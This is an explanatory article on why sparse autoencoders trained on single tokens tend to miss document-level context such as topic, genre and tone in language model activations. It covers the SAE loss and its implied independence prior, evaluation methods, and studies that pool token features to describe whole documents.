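# Why sparse autoencoders struggle to capture document-level context in language model activations

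## Sparse autoencoders and the levels of information in text

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to interpret a language model's internal computation. It takes the vector of numbers at one point in that computation and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as a French word, a closing bracket or a discussion of kidney disease. An ordinary SAE rewrites the vector for one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and many of its directions track words, punctuation and short phrases. Directions for the topic, style or purpose of a whole passage are rarer or harder to find.

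*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) considers two explanations for why SAEs struggle to capture document-level context. Language models may hold little beyond the surface statistics that help predict the next word, in which case SAEs reflect the models' shallow contents fairly. Or the models may hold richer information that the SAE method is biased against. Bhalla and colleagues think the second explanation is more plausible, and the way a language model builds its activations gives some reason to agree.

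### What one activation contains

A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has one vector for every token position, called the activation and written $x_t$ for position $t$. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model often used in this research, each activation has 2,304 entries.

Today's language models are mostly transformers, and a transformer layer changes the activations in two steps. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write them as

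$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ collects the activations of all positions after layer $\ell$, so that $x_t$ is its entry for position $t$ at whichever layer one has chosen to study. The attention step (Attn) brings information from other positions to the current one. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position by itself. Both add their output to what is already there, which makes $x_t$ a running total: the token's own starting vector plus everything the layers so far have written at that position. Attention in these models runs in one direction only. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) puts it, the activation at position $t$ depends on the text up to $t$ and on nothing after it.

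A per-token SAE, which encodes and reconstructs each activation separately, therefore receives context from earlier text. The word "dominance" has different activations in a genetics exam and a history of the Roman navy because attention has already mixed the earlier text into the vector. The activation cannot draw on later text, so no feature can be expected to identify a genetics question from its opening words if nothing in them marks it as genetics.

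In principle, a single activation vector preserves all of the earlier text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in standard transformers two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token, and it reports no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models. But the difference between two vectors can be too small or too tangled for any practical method to use, and the paper's algorithm for reconstructing a prompt needs the activations at every position, not just the last.

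In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) give better evidence that the information is usable. They took the activations of a model with three billion parameters at the line break between two paragraphs and trained a linear map from those activations to a vector that a separate system could turn back into text. They then had a language model compare the decoded text with the paragraph that actually followed. The decoded text was at least in a related subject area in 76% of cases, against 4% for text that the model generated with no context, but only 3% of the decoded paragraphs shared details with some supporting facts. Decoding an outline of the whole answer from the end of the prompt worked less well, with the general subject often right but the particulars mostly lost. The method used several layers, whereas an SAE normally reads one, and Pochinkov and colleagues warn that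 a trained decoder may infer a plan from correlations when the model has none. Still, a linear map could recover the broad subject from a single position, and that is the kind of information one would want a document-level feature to show.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites it

The entries of $x_t$ cannot be interpreted one by one, because a single entry typically responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, under which a model encodes far more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis because single units can respond to unrelated concepts for other reasons too. If the hypothesis holds, one can try to find the concepts' directions by looking for a large set of which only a few are needed at a time, since most concepts are irrelevant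 to most tokens.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation into a long list of numbers $z_t$, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation $\hat{x}_t$:

$$z_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x_t - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x}_t = b_{\mathrm{pre}} + \sum_i z_{t,i}\, d_i .$$

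ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vectors $d_i$ are the columns of the decoder's matrix. A feature is one such direction together with the number $z_{t,i}$ that gives its strength at position $t$, and the full set of features is the dictionary. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets $b$ to make the loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z_t \rVert_1 .$$

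The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

That penalty also shrinks the features that should be strong. Gao and colleagues used TopK instead, which keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z_t$, sets the others to zero and leaves the squared error as the main loss. Every token gets the same sparsity budget, $k$, however much there is to describe. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed this by keeping the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ activations, so that tokens use $k$ features only on average. Their SAE used a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The tokens with the fewest features were mostly the marker that opens a text, where there is little to encode. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the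 selection across the batch, so that a token's features no longer depend on the other tokens in the batch.

Sparse autoencoders typically use only a small fraction of their features for each activation. Bhalla and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 features with an average of 20 active. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 65,536 features with 128 active, or about 0.2%. The dictionary has to be large because a language model learns many concepts, and Gao and colleagues used as many as 16 million features for GPT-4. The number of active features, $k$, has to be small because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions, and a trivial reconstruction doesn't separate concepts. However, Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each activation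 its own direction, and would be completely uninteresting. Training for low error with few active features is therefore a way to find meaningful features, but doesn't guarantee them. The loss also doesn't refer to sentences or documents. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that the BatchTopK loss amounts to treating the codes of different tokens as independent draws.

### Levels of information in an exam question

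Consider a short question of the kind found in a school genetics exam:

> A breeder crosses a red-flowered snapdragon with a white-flowered one, and every seedling bears pink flowers. Which pattern of inheritance explains this? (A) complete dominance (B) incomplete dominance (C) codominance (D) sex linkage

A reader takes in several things at once here, and they hold over stretches of very different length.

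| Level | Features one would hope to find | Where they should be active |
|---|---|---|
| Token | the word "pink"; a capital letter that opens a sentence; the letter of an answer option | on one or two tokens |
| Sentence | the outcome of an experiment; a request for an explanation; a list of alternatives | through one sentence or clause |
| Document | genetics; a multiple-choice exam; a dry textbook tone; the task of choosing one correct answer | from the point where the text makes it clear until the end |

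Bhalla and colleagues divide information more coarsely, into high-level information, which does not depend on the particular token (meaning, intent), and low-level information, which does (a word's grammatical gender). They assume that high-level information stays nearly constant from one token to the next. In a sentence about photosynthesis, a feature for plant biology should be active throughout, while a feature for plural nouns should be active only on words such as "plants".

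How long a property of a text lasts is distinct from whether it depends on wording, though lasting properties are often independent of wording too. A feature for a writer changing plans would be high-level, because people announce a change of plan in many different words, yet it should be active for a sentence at most. Capitalization is a surface property, but it lasts for the whole document if the text is typed entirely in capitals. Document-level context (topic, genre, tone, speaker or task) is hard to capture because it mostly spans long stretches of text and doesn't depend on particular words.

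A feature with the right meaning may also be inactive in places where that meaning applies. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that conceptual features of per-token SAEs commonly fire at scattered positions across a text. In the snapdragon question, a genetics feature might fire on "crosses", "inheritance" and "dominance" but stay at zero on the words between. Summing its activity over the passage would recover the topic, but inspecting the features active on the word "explains" would not.

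### How researchers judge a dictionary

The most common figure is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the SAE's error with the error of a lazy rival that always predicts the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert_2^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}.$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a dictionary that does no better than predicting the average activation scores 0. (Gao and colleagues report the fraction on the right, so lower is better in their results.) FVE is a poor measure of how well a dictionary captures context. If the genre of a text accounted for 1% of the variance in the activations, a dictionary that dropped genre would lose only 0.01. FVE also depends on what the SAE has to produce. Wang and colleagues note that predicting a neighbouring passage is harder than reconstructing the given passage,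 so a lower score on the harder task need not mean a worse dictionary.

FVE does not measure what the features stand for, so researchers now rely largely on automated interpretation to learn this. A language model receives text excerpts on which a feature is active and writes a short description of what they have in common. A language model then receives the description and further excerpts, and predicts where the feature fires. The excerpts used to write the description can include weaker activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten top examples with five from each quartile of the feature's nonzero values, and has two language models test each other's descriptions. The model can make predictions for whole excerpts, which *Group-SAE* (2024) calls detection, or for individual tokens, which it calls fuzzing.

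These scores can be misleading. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every "stop" still earned a high score, because the scoring rewarded finding true cases far more than it penalized false ones. Short excerpts create a further problem for document-level features. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), the language model that wrote the descriptions saw 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each. The snapdragon question would not fit into one of these excerpts, so the model could easily label a feature for exam questions as one for flowers or answer letters.

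Sparse probes start with a property that the researcher has already chosen, such as whether a text is about genetics. The researcher takes texts labelled for that property, picks a few features whose average activity differs most between the two groups, and trains a simple classifier on those features alone. Bhalla and colleagues did this with 1, 5, 10 and 20 features, and compared the results with dense probes, which can use every feature or the original activation. Gao and colleagues used single-feature probes on 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as sentiment and language identification. They concede that the test depends heavily on assumptions about which features are natural. A dictionary might contain sensible features for properties that no one thought to label.

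Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model does. While the model is generating text, one adds a multiple of the feature's direction to its activations,

$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \alpha\, d_i ,$$

and observes the output. If adding a supposed genetics direction pulls a cookery lesson towards heredity, the direction has some causal hold on the topic. Barez and colleagues would also want to know whether removing the feature takes the concept away, and whether the intervention changes anything else. A good result in steering still leaves open whether the feature is active on the right texts when nobody interferes, since the intervention bypasses the encoder and uses only the decoder's direction.

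### Absent, unreliable or buried

When people say SAEs miss document-level context, they can mean that the dictionary has no feature for it. Probes can test this. If a dense probe can read the topic from $x_t$ but not from the features, the encoding has lost it. If a dense probe on the features succeeds where a sparse one fails, the topic is spread over many features and has no single feature of its own. Even when a feature is clearly missing, chance may be part of the reason. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an SAE's features reappear when researchers retrain it from a different random start, and that rare or context-specific features vary most.

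A feature can also exist but be unreliable. Wang and colleagues show one that fires on the word "wait" both where a text abandons a line of reasoning and where somebody is waiting at an entrance, although a writer can abandon a line of reasoning without using the word. Absorption causes the opposite error, in which a general feature does not fire where it should because a more specific feature has taken over part of its role. In the example Barez and colleagues use, a feature for words starting with S does not fire on "short" because a feature for "short" has taken its place. Similarly, a genetics feature could fail to fire on "codominance" if the dictionary held a feature for that term. The label "genetics" would still look right on the examples where the feature did fire.

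A document-level feature may also exist and work well but be hard to find. Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 features at random from an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. They counted a feature as high-level if at least six of ten strongly activating examples, all from different documents, shared a meaning or function that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain. By this standard, 17.2% were high-level, which would be about 11,000 features in a dictionary of 65,536. But with an average of 128 features active per token, a 500-token passage yields 64,000 nonzero values, and the few that identify it as a genetics exam are mixed in with those for commas, plurals and capital letters. A researcher who already has texts labelled by subject can find them with a sparse probe. Someone trying to discover what a model represents has no such labels, so a feature that is hard to find may be little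 more useful to them than a missing one, although a better way of sorting the existing features could be enough to solve this.

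## Why training on single tokens favours local features

The loss of a per-token SAE is a sum with one term for each token, and no term compares the features of different tokens. If all the activations in a training set were shuffled into random order, the documents would be lost, but a TopK SAE with the same weights would have exactly the same loss. So nothing in the loss favours using the same feature on neighbouring tokens. *Priors in Time*, by Ekdeep Singh Lubana, Can Rager, Sai Hindupur and colleagues, formalises this argument and compares it with measurements of how activations change over the course of a text.

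### The independence prior

Lubana and colleagues interpret the SAE loss in terms of probability. To judge a proposed explanation of some data, a statistician multiplies how well it fits the data by how plausible it was beforehand, which is its prior probability. Taking negative logarithms turns that product into a sum with the same form as the SAE loss. The squared error corresponds to the fit, and the sparsity penalty to the prior. One can therefore work out which prior a given penalty implies.

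For a text of $T$ tokens, the penalty is a sum over positions, and the exponential of a sum is a product. This gives Proposition 4.1:

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \;\propto\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\big(-\lambda R(z_t) - \tilde\lambda\, \tilde g(z_t)\big) \;=\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t).$$

Here $R$ is the penalty, such as the total strength of the active features, and $\tilde g$ limits how many features can be active, as in TopK. When a joint probability splits into one factor per position, the positions are independent, and because all the factors have the same form, every position has the same distribution. Knowing which features were active on the last hundred tokens would therefore not help you predict which will be active on the next.

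The proposition covers ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. A JumpReLU SAE sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. For TopK, the prior gives every set of $k$ features the same probability at every position. With 16,000 features and $k = 20$, roughly the sizes Bhalla and colleagues used, two neighbouring tokens would share $20 \times 20 / 16{,}000 = 0.025$ features on average. Real neighbouring tokens in a genetics exam should share several, including features for the subject, the language and the format.

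BatchTopK fits the proposition less well because tokens in a batch share one limit on active features. An extra feature on one token leaves one fewer for the rest, so the tokens are not fully independent. Lubana and colleagues get their product by replacing the shared limit with a fixed penalty for each active feature. The difference should hardly matter in a large batch.

This prior also implies that the number of active features follows the same distribution at every position. The second token of a document therefore has the same expected number of features as the five-hundredth, even though it has almost no context behind it. A TopK SAE enforces this by activating the same number of features for every token. A BatchTopK SAE can use more features on late tokens than on early ones, so the assumption restricts it only fairly weakly.

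The independence prior doesn't favour features that stay active across many tokens, but it doesn't penalise them either. Under the TopK prior, every set of $k$ features is equally probable, whether or not it repeats the previous set. A code that keeps the genetics feature active for 200 tokens therefore has exactly the same prior probability as a code that replaces all its features at each token. If features were drawn at random from this prior, the chance that a given feature would be active on 200 tokens in a row would be $(1/800)^{200}$, which is practically zero. But an SAE is trained to produce codes that fit the activations well. Since attention has mixed the earlier text into each activation, neighbouring activations can be alike, in which case the encoder will give them similar features.

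### What a lasting feature costs

Training favours local features because a feature uses a place in the sparsity budget on every token where it is active. A feature that is active on 200 tokens uses 200 places, even if it gives the same information each time.

Suppose a passage has 200 tokens and the SAE can activate one more feature at each token. A feature for the passage's topic would reduce the squared error by 0.5 units at every token, but a token-specific feature, such as one for the word "pink", a comma or a plural ending, would reduce it by 2 units. Training therefore favours the token-specific feature at every token. Representing the topic once for the whole passage would reduce the total error by 100 units with a single activation, but a per-token SAE cannot do this because it encodes each token separately.

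| How the topic or the token-specific features use the free slots | Slots used | Error saved | Saved per slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token-specific feature at every token | 200 | 400 | 2 |
| The topic feature at every token | 200 | 100 | 0.5 |
| The topic stated once for the whole passage | 1 | 100 | 100 |

If a token-specific feature reduces reconstruction error by 2 units at each position in a 200-token passage and a topic feature reduces it by 0.5, an SAE with one slot to fill at each position will use the token-specific feature every time, saving 400 units over the passage instead of 100. If the SAE could encode the topic once for all 200 tokens, that single slot would save 100 units, fifty times as much as a slot used for a token-specific feature.

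I̶n̶v̶e̶n̶t̶e̶d̶

 as these numbers are, the mechanism behind them follows from the squared error. If a feature's direction has length one and is at right angles to the other active directions, including it at strength $z$ reduces the squared error by $z^2$. The topic feature in the example has a strength of about 0.7 and the token-specific one about 1.4, so a feature that is twice as strong saves four times as much. TopK keeps the strongest features and so makes the same choice. The older L1 penalty has no slots but leads to a similar result. It sets to zero any feature weaker than $\lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 1.5$ the topic would vanish from all 200 tokens, while the token-specific features would survive at reduced strength.

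The example also suggests that a topic feature would fire on tokens with little token-specific information to describe. Suppose that on 40 of the 200 tokens, the best remaining token-specific feature saved only 0.3 units, less than the topic feature's 0.5. The topic feature would take the slot on those 40 tokens and stay at zero on the other 160, saving 20 units out of a possible 100. This would explain the scattered firing reported in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, although absorption could produce the same pattern.

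A dictionary can still have topic features. With a larger $k$, the topic feature gets a slot once the stronger token-specific features have theirs. A feature also doesn't need a slot on every token to earn a place in the dictionary. A genetics feature that helps on even 40 tokens of every genetics passage reduces the total error more than a feature for the word "snapdragon", which might appear twice. Only a feature that almost never gets a slot is likely to disappear, because training mainly adjusts a feature where it is active. Wang and colleagues found high-level features in an ordinary dictionary, which would be hard to explain if the loss ruled out lasting features altogether. However, the loss makes such a feature much less likely to be active on every token where it applies.

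Wang and colleagues explain the problem somewhat differently. They group ordinary BatchTopK SAEs with the contrastive temporal SAE (T-SAE) of Bhalla and colleagues, which trains some features to agree on adjacent tokens, because both still have to reproduce each token's own activation. Linking the features of neighbouring tokens should largely solve the problem if the independence prior is the main cause. It will help less if the main cause is the reconstruction target, because the token-specific details remain in the activation and leaving them out still adds a penalty of 2 units per token. In that case, one would have to change what the SAE reconstructs.

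### When the budget is too small for the data

Lubana and colleagues have a second argument, about data that vary smoothly. Suppose that activations lie on a smooth surface, and that from an activation $x$ one can move along the surface in $m$ independent directions. Proposition 4.2 says that if an SAE reconstructs the data with low error but has only $K$ active features, with $K$ smaller than $m$, then some points near $x$ must have different sets of active features. (The main text also allows $K = m$, but the proof needs $K$ to be smaller.)

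The proof relies on counting dimensions. One feature can only move the reconstruction along a line, so it can't match points that vary across a two-dimensional surface. More generally, a fixed set of $K$ features covers a flat region of at most $K$ dimensions, so the SAE has to use different features on different parts of a surface with more than $K$ dimensions.

If a model's activations drift gradually as a story unfolds, the SAE might represent successive stages with different features, and a researcher would see several unrelated features instead of one gradual change. Lubana and colleagues connect this to feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace a broader one. But the proposition doesn't establish how many features change, or which. An SAE with 20 active features could replace one of them and keep the genetics feature throughout. The proposition therefore shows that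 a small budget of active features can fragment context, but gives no particular reason to expect document-level features to be the ones lost. The proposition appears in the 2025 version of the paper, but not in the theory sections of the ICLR 2026 version.

### How much activations share with earlier tokens

An independence prior would do little harm if activations were independent. To test whether they are, Lubana and colleagues measured the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on samples from the Pile, a large text dataset.

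They began with the number of directions in which activations vary at a given position, known as the intrinsic dimension. They took the activations at position $t$ in many different texts, scaled them to length one, and computed

$$d(t) = \frac{1}{\operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}\, \cos^2\!\big(x_t^{(i)},\, x_t^{(j)}\big)},$$

where $i$ and $j$ stand for different texts. If all the activations pointed the same way, $d(t)$ would be 1, and if they were spread evenly over 300 perpendicular directions, it would be about 300. It rose steadily with position. When Lubana and colleagues shuffled the positions within each text, it stayed nearly constant. They conclude that activations become denser as context accumulates, so that later tokens need more features.

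The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion, because $d(t)$ compares different texts at the same position. Suppose every text has exactly one of a thousand topics. After three tokens the topics are still unclear and the activations look much alike. After 500 tokens the activations point in a thousand different directions, so $d(t)$ has risen a great deal, but each activation still needs only one topic feature. The measured rise is therefore good evidence that context builds up in the activations, but weaker evidence that a fixed budget becomes too small. It also doesn't measure the local dimension that Proposition 4.2 refers to.

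Lubana and colleagues also measured how well earlier activations can reconstruct the current one, $x_t$. With 500 earlier tokens, the combination of activations closest to $x_t$ accounted for up to 80% of the variance.

Some of that 80% is chance. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries, so 500 random directions would capture about 500/2,304, or 22%, of any vector on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 entries, they would capture about 12%. Lubana and colleagues include random directions and the first token as baselines, and 80% is far above what random directions should give. But random directions are an easy baseline to beat. All texts contain nouns, commas and common grammar, so activations from unrelated texts probably vary along many of the same directions. Five hundred activations from an unrelated document might also reproduce a good part of $x_t$.

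The calculation behind the 80% figure also uses $x_t$ itself to choose up to 500 coefficients, so it isn't a prediction in the usual sense. When Lubana and colleagues trained a module to reconstruct each activation as a weighted mix of earlier ones, it explained only 29% to 40% of the variance, depending on the kind of text. That still contradicts independence, but it leaves much more of the variance for the current token to explain.

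Further results show that the similarity between an activation and one a fixed distance back depends on the position in the text, so a rule about neighbouring tokens that suits the start of a document may not suit the middle. In short children's stories, the slowest tenth of the frequencies in the activations, meaning changes that take 20 tokens or more to complete a cycle, contained about half of the signal. If activations were independent from token to token, that share would be only about a tenth. Part of the slow half may be a constant shared by all texts, which would not help identify a topic.

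*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks at individual features and compares natural documents with shuffled ones, a control that the 80% figure lacks. It measures how far activations still point along a feature's direction after the feature fires, compared with the average over all tokens. In two models and two families of SAEs, this signal faded more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones. A second experiment added a contribution from the features active some tokens earlier to the reconstruction of the current activation. This improved the reconstruction when the earlier features came from the same document, but not when they came from shuffled documents.

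This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism in the slot example. If a genetics feature fires on "crosses" but not on the next six words, the activations of those words may still point somewhat in the genetics direction, but too weakly for the feature to get a slot. The measurement is not conclusive, because feature directions overlap and other features typical of genetics texts could produce some of the signal. But shuffled documents would have removed the effect of anything common to all text, so the remaining signal does depend on the document.

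### Other explanations

Some early SAEs had a simpler problem with long texts. In 2024, SAEs for GPT-2 small were trained only on stretches of 128 tokens. On longer texts, they worked well for about the first 128 tokens, but then their errors and number of active features rose sharply. Early layers were the worst affected, while the last layer was fine until around 200 tokens. The obvious remedy is to train on longer texts.

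Short training texts can't explain the bias towards local features, though. They made the reconstruction as a whole worse, and only past the training length, whereas features follow individual words even in much shorter texts. Lubana and colleagues grouped tokens by their SAE features in stories of up to about 100 tokens, and different occurrences of "and" ended up together regardless of what was happening in the story at that point.

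A language model might also store its summary of a sentence or paragraph at a few positions, such as full stops and line breaks. Activations at ordinary words would then contain little about the topic, and an SAE that showed no topic feature there would be accurate. Pochinkov and colleagues recovered the subject of a paragraph from the line break before it, which is consistent with this explanation but equally consistent with every position holding the subject. The lingering signals reported in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* suggest that at least some of the information is more widespread.

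If models do store summaries this way, document-level features should be easier for an SAE to learn. In the slot example, the topic feature doesn't get a slot because its 100 units of saving are spread over 200 tokens. If all 100 were at one full stop, it would easily get a slot there, particularly as a full stop has little else to describe. Storage at a few positions could therefore explain why topic features fire at scattered places, but it doesn't explain their absence well. Probing for the topic at every position, including ordinary words, would show whether the summaries are confined to a few places.

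The labels could also be wrong, since a language model that sees one highlighted word in a short excerpt may simply name the word. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) provides a check that doesn't use labels. It takes the top-ranked candidates for reasoning features and calculates what share of each one's total activation falls on the 30 vocabulary tokens where it is strongest on average. A feature that stayed active through a whole passage would spread its activation across all the text, including words like "the" and "of", so a high share suggests that the feature depends on particular words.

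Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of the candidates had more than half of their activation on 30 tokens. At layer 17 of Gemma 3 12B, the figure was 41 out of 100 on one set of reasoning texts and 73 out of 100 on another, so this concentration depends on the texts as well as the features. The candidates are not a random sample of a dictionary. Still, the pattern is in the activations themselves, so careless labelling can exaggerate the bias towards words but can't be its only cause.

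Model activations do contain slowly changing information, but SAE features reflect it less well than they reflect quickly changing information. Lubana and colleagues split the activations of short stories into a slow half and a fast half, and compared each half with the SAE's features. Their score measures whether two sets of vectors treat the same tokens as similar, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow half, which is still well above zero, and 0.54 with the fast half. Their own method, Temporal Feature Analysis, separates what earlier tokens predict from what is new, and its predicted part scored 0.75 with the slow half. That part is a weighted mix of earlier tokens and was likely to change slowly in any case, so I would put more weight on the scores of the ordinary SAEs.

 

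Slowness is also relative to the length of the text. In a 100-token story, an episode such as choosing a present in a shop counts as slow-changing, but the topic or genre of a long document would last far longer.

The layer may also matter. Lubana and colleagues mostly studied layers about halfway through each model. When they trained their method at layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 81% of the way through, the part predicted from context no longer dominated. They suggest that a model discards context in its late layers, when it only has to predict the next token, and that the assumptions behind ordinary SAEs may suit those layers well. A researcher who finds no document-level features in a late layer should therefore try a middle layer before attributing their absence to the SAE.

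## What ordinary token features reveal about whole documents

A topic feature that fires on only a few tokens in a passage can still identify the passage's topic, so one can describe a whole document by collecting the features that fire anywhere in it. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this with an ordinary per-token SAE in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, and their results are the best evidence that such SAEs capture information about whole documents.

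### From tokens to one vector

The procedure needs a "reader" model to process each document, which doesn't have to be the model that wrote it. Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B and took its activations at layer 50. An SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on chatbot conversations then encoded each token's activation with a dictionary of 65,536 features. For each feature, Jiang and colleagues kept only the largest value anywhere in the document's $T$ tokens:

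$$v_i = \max_{1 \le t \le T} z_{t,i}.$$

This is maximum pooling. If a genetics feature had a strength of 3 on "crosses", 5 on "inheritance" and 0 everywhere else in the snapdragon question, its entry in the pooled vector would be 5. A document of any length becomes one vector with 65,536 entries. Descriptions already existed for 61,521 of the features. When Jiang and colleagues wanted a better description of a feature, they had a language model write one from ten texts on which the feature fired and ten on which it didn't.

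One can use the strengths in this vector directly, or record only whether each feature fired at all.

### Tone, genre and the habits of models

Jiang and colleagues tested whether pooled features match known properties of documents. They had a language model rewrite chatbot responses in 13 tones and collected film descriptions labelled by genre. For each tone or genre, they found the five features whose frequency differed most between documents with and without it. GPT-5 then compared the descriptions of these features with the true label, giving a score of 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one.

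Ordinary token features did about as well as GPT-5, a strong language model, on tone but worse on genre. The features averaged 0.80 for tone and 0.75 for genre, while GPT-5 scored 0.78 and 0.90 when it read the texts and described the main difference itself. The top feature for romance films was for "will they/won't they" plots, which clearly captures more than a single word. The top feature for an imaginative tone, which was for groups gathering to share stories, scored 0.

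Jiang and colleagues then compared models' responses to 1,000 chat prompts. A language model summarized the features that differed most in at most ten hypotheses, and a language model judge checked each response for the proposed property. Grok-4 asked for more context or details 45.6 percentage points more often than GPT-5, which ranked second. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with an eager phrase such as "Of course!" 50.9 points more often than the next model.

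Comparisons made entirely by language models used over 25 million tokens in this experiment, versus 3.5 million with pooled SAE features, and found smaller differences on average. But one of them found that Grok-4 tends to end by inviting further questions, and measured almost the same difference as the SAE method did (46.1 and 46.3 points). Jiang and colleagues note that the SAE hypotheses were more granular, while the language models proposed broader qualities such as flawed reasoning. Saying that a response opens with "Of course!" describes it well, but the phrase is only a few tokens long, so a purely local feature could detect it.

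The study of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, has a different problem. Jiang and colleagues selected features that became more frequent with each model. A language model described one of them as explanations that acknowledge trade-offs or critiques, which sounds high-level, and the judge confirmed that such explanations became more common. However, the language model received positive examples only from GPT-5 and negative examples only from GPT-3.5-turbo, so it might have described a general difference between the two models instead of what made the feature fire. The trend in the responses can be real even if the description of the feature is wrong.

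### An unexpected phrase in Tulu-3's training data

Pooled features can also reveal properties that tend to occur together. If $P(i)$ is the share of documents in which feature $i$ fires, and $P(i,j)$ the share in which both $i$ and $j$ fire, the normalised pointwise mutual information is

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\log P(i,j)}.$$

The score is 0 if the two features are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Jiang and colleagues looked for pairs with high scores but dissimilar descriptions, because a link between "dog" and "pet" would be expected.

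They applied this to 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tulu-3, a model based on Llama 3.1 8B. Features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a notation for formulas) in the prompts correlated with features for hope in the responses. Reading the examples showed that this was because many answers to mathematics problems contained "I hope it is correct". A language model that searched the same data in batches of 1,000 texts proposed 100 correlations but missed this one.

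Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts to test whether Tulu-3 had learned the pattern. It had, and it used the phrase even for programming problems if they had several parts and involved a character. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never used it. The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the training data.

The result depends on both local and wider information. A feature for "hope" could respond to the word alone, but whether a prompt contains a problem with several parts and a character depends on the whole prompt. Jiang and colleagues got their first clue from the pooled features, then identified the full pattern by comparing examples and testing new prompts.

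### Clustering and retrieval

Most systems for sorting or searching texts use text embeddings. A separate model turns each whole text into a single vector, and similar texts get similar vectors. Jiang and colleagues compared pooled features with such embeddings on 960 artificial news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, writing style and focus on the past, present or future. When they kept only the features whose descriptions fitted one of these properties, they could group the paragraphs by that property, whereas grouping with the text embeddings still separated them by topic.

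The same approach grouped 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems by their style of reasoning, but words such as "First", "Then", "so" and "since" identified two of the three groups. When it grouped film descriptions using all the features, the groups mostly reflected whether a description began with "A" or "An", with "The story of", or with the main character's name. Text embeddings grouped the same films by genre. Wording seems to have dominated the full set of token features, even though the dictionary included genre features. Jiang and colleagues also failed to recover the sentiment or emotion of tweets. One possible reason they give is that a dictionary with many features for sadness and few for surprise may separate kinds of sadness before it separates sadness from surprise.

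The retrieval test used six collections of 10,000 texts, with 30 to 50 queries for each. The queries described properties of a text, such as hedging or a dystopian setting, and a language model judged which texts had them. To answer a query, the SAE method finds features with suitable descriptions and ranks texts by a weighted sum of those features' pooled values. The strongest baseline combined OpenAI's text embeddings with example phrases that a language model wrote for each query.

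The scores below are mean average precision. For each relevant text in a query's ranked results, precision is the share of results up to and including that text that are relevant. Average precision is the average of those shares, and the score is its mean over all queries. A perfect ranking scores 1.

| Collection | Text embeddings with example phrases | Pooled SAE features | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
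| Chat prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chat responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

Pooled features did clearly better on three of the six collections and worse on one. Combining the two methods gave the best result on five, so each probably finds texts that the other misses.

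Results for individual queries are more informative. For the query about responses that repeat themselves or get stuck in a loop, the score rose from 0.129 with text embeddings to 0.532 with pooled features. The embeddings returned texts about models losing track of a conversation, while the pooled features returned texts that repeated themselves. No single word shows that a text is repetitive, so a feature that fires on repetition must draw on the earlier text. This is good evidence that some per-token features respond to more than the current word.

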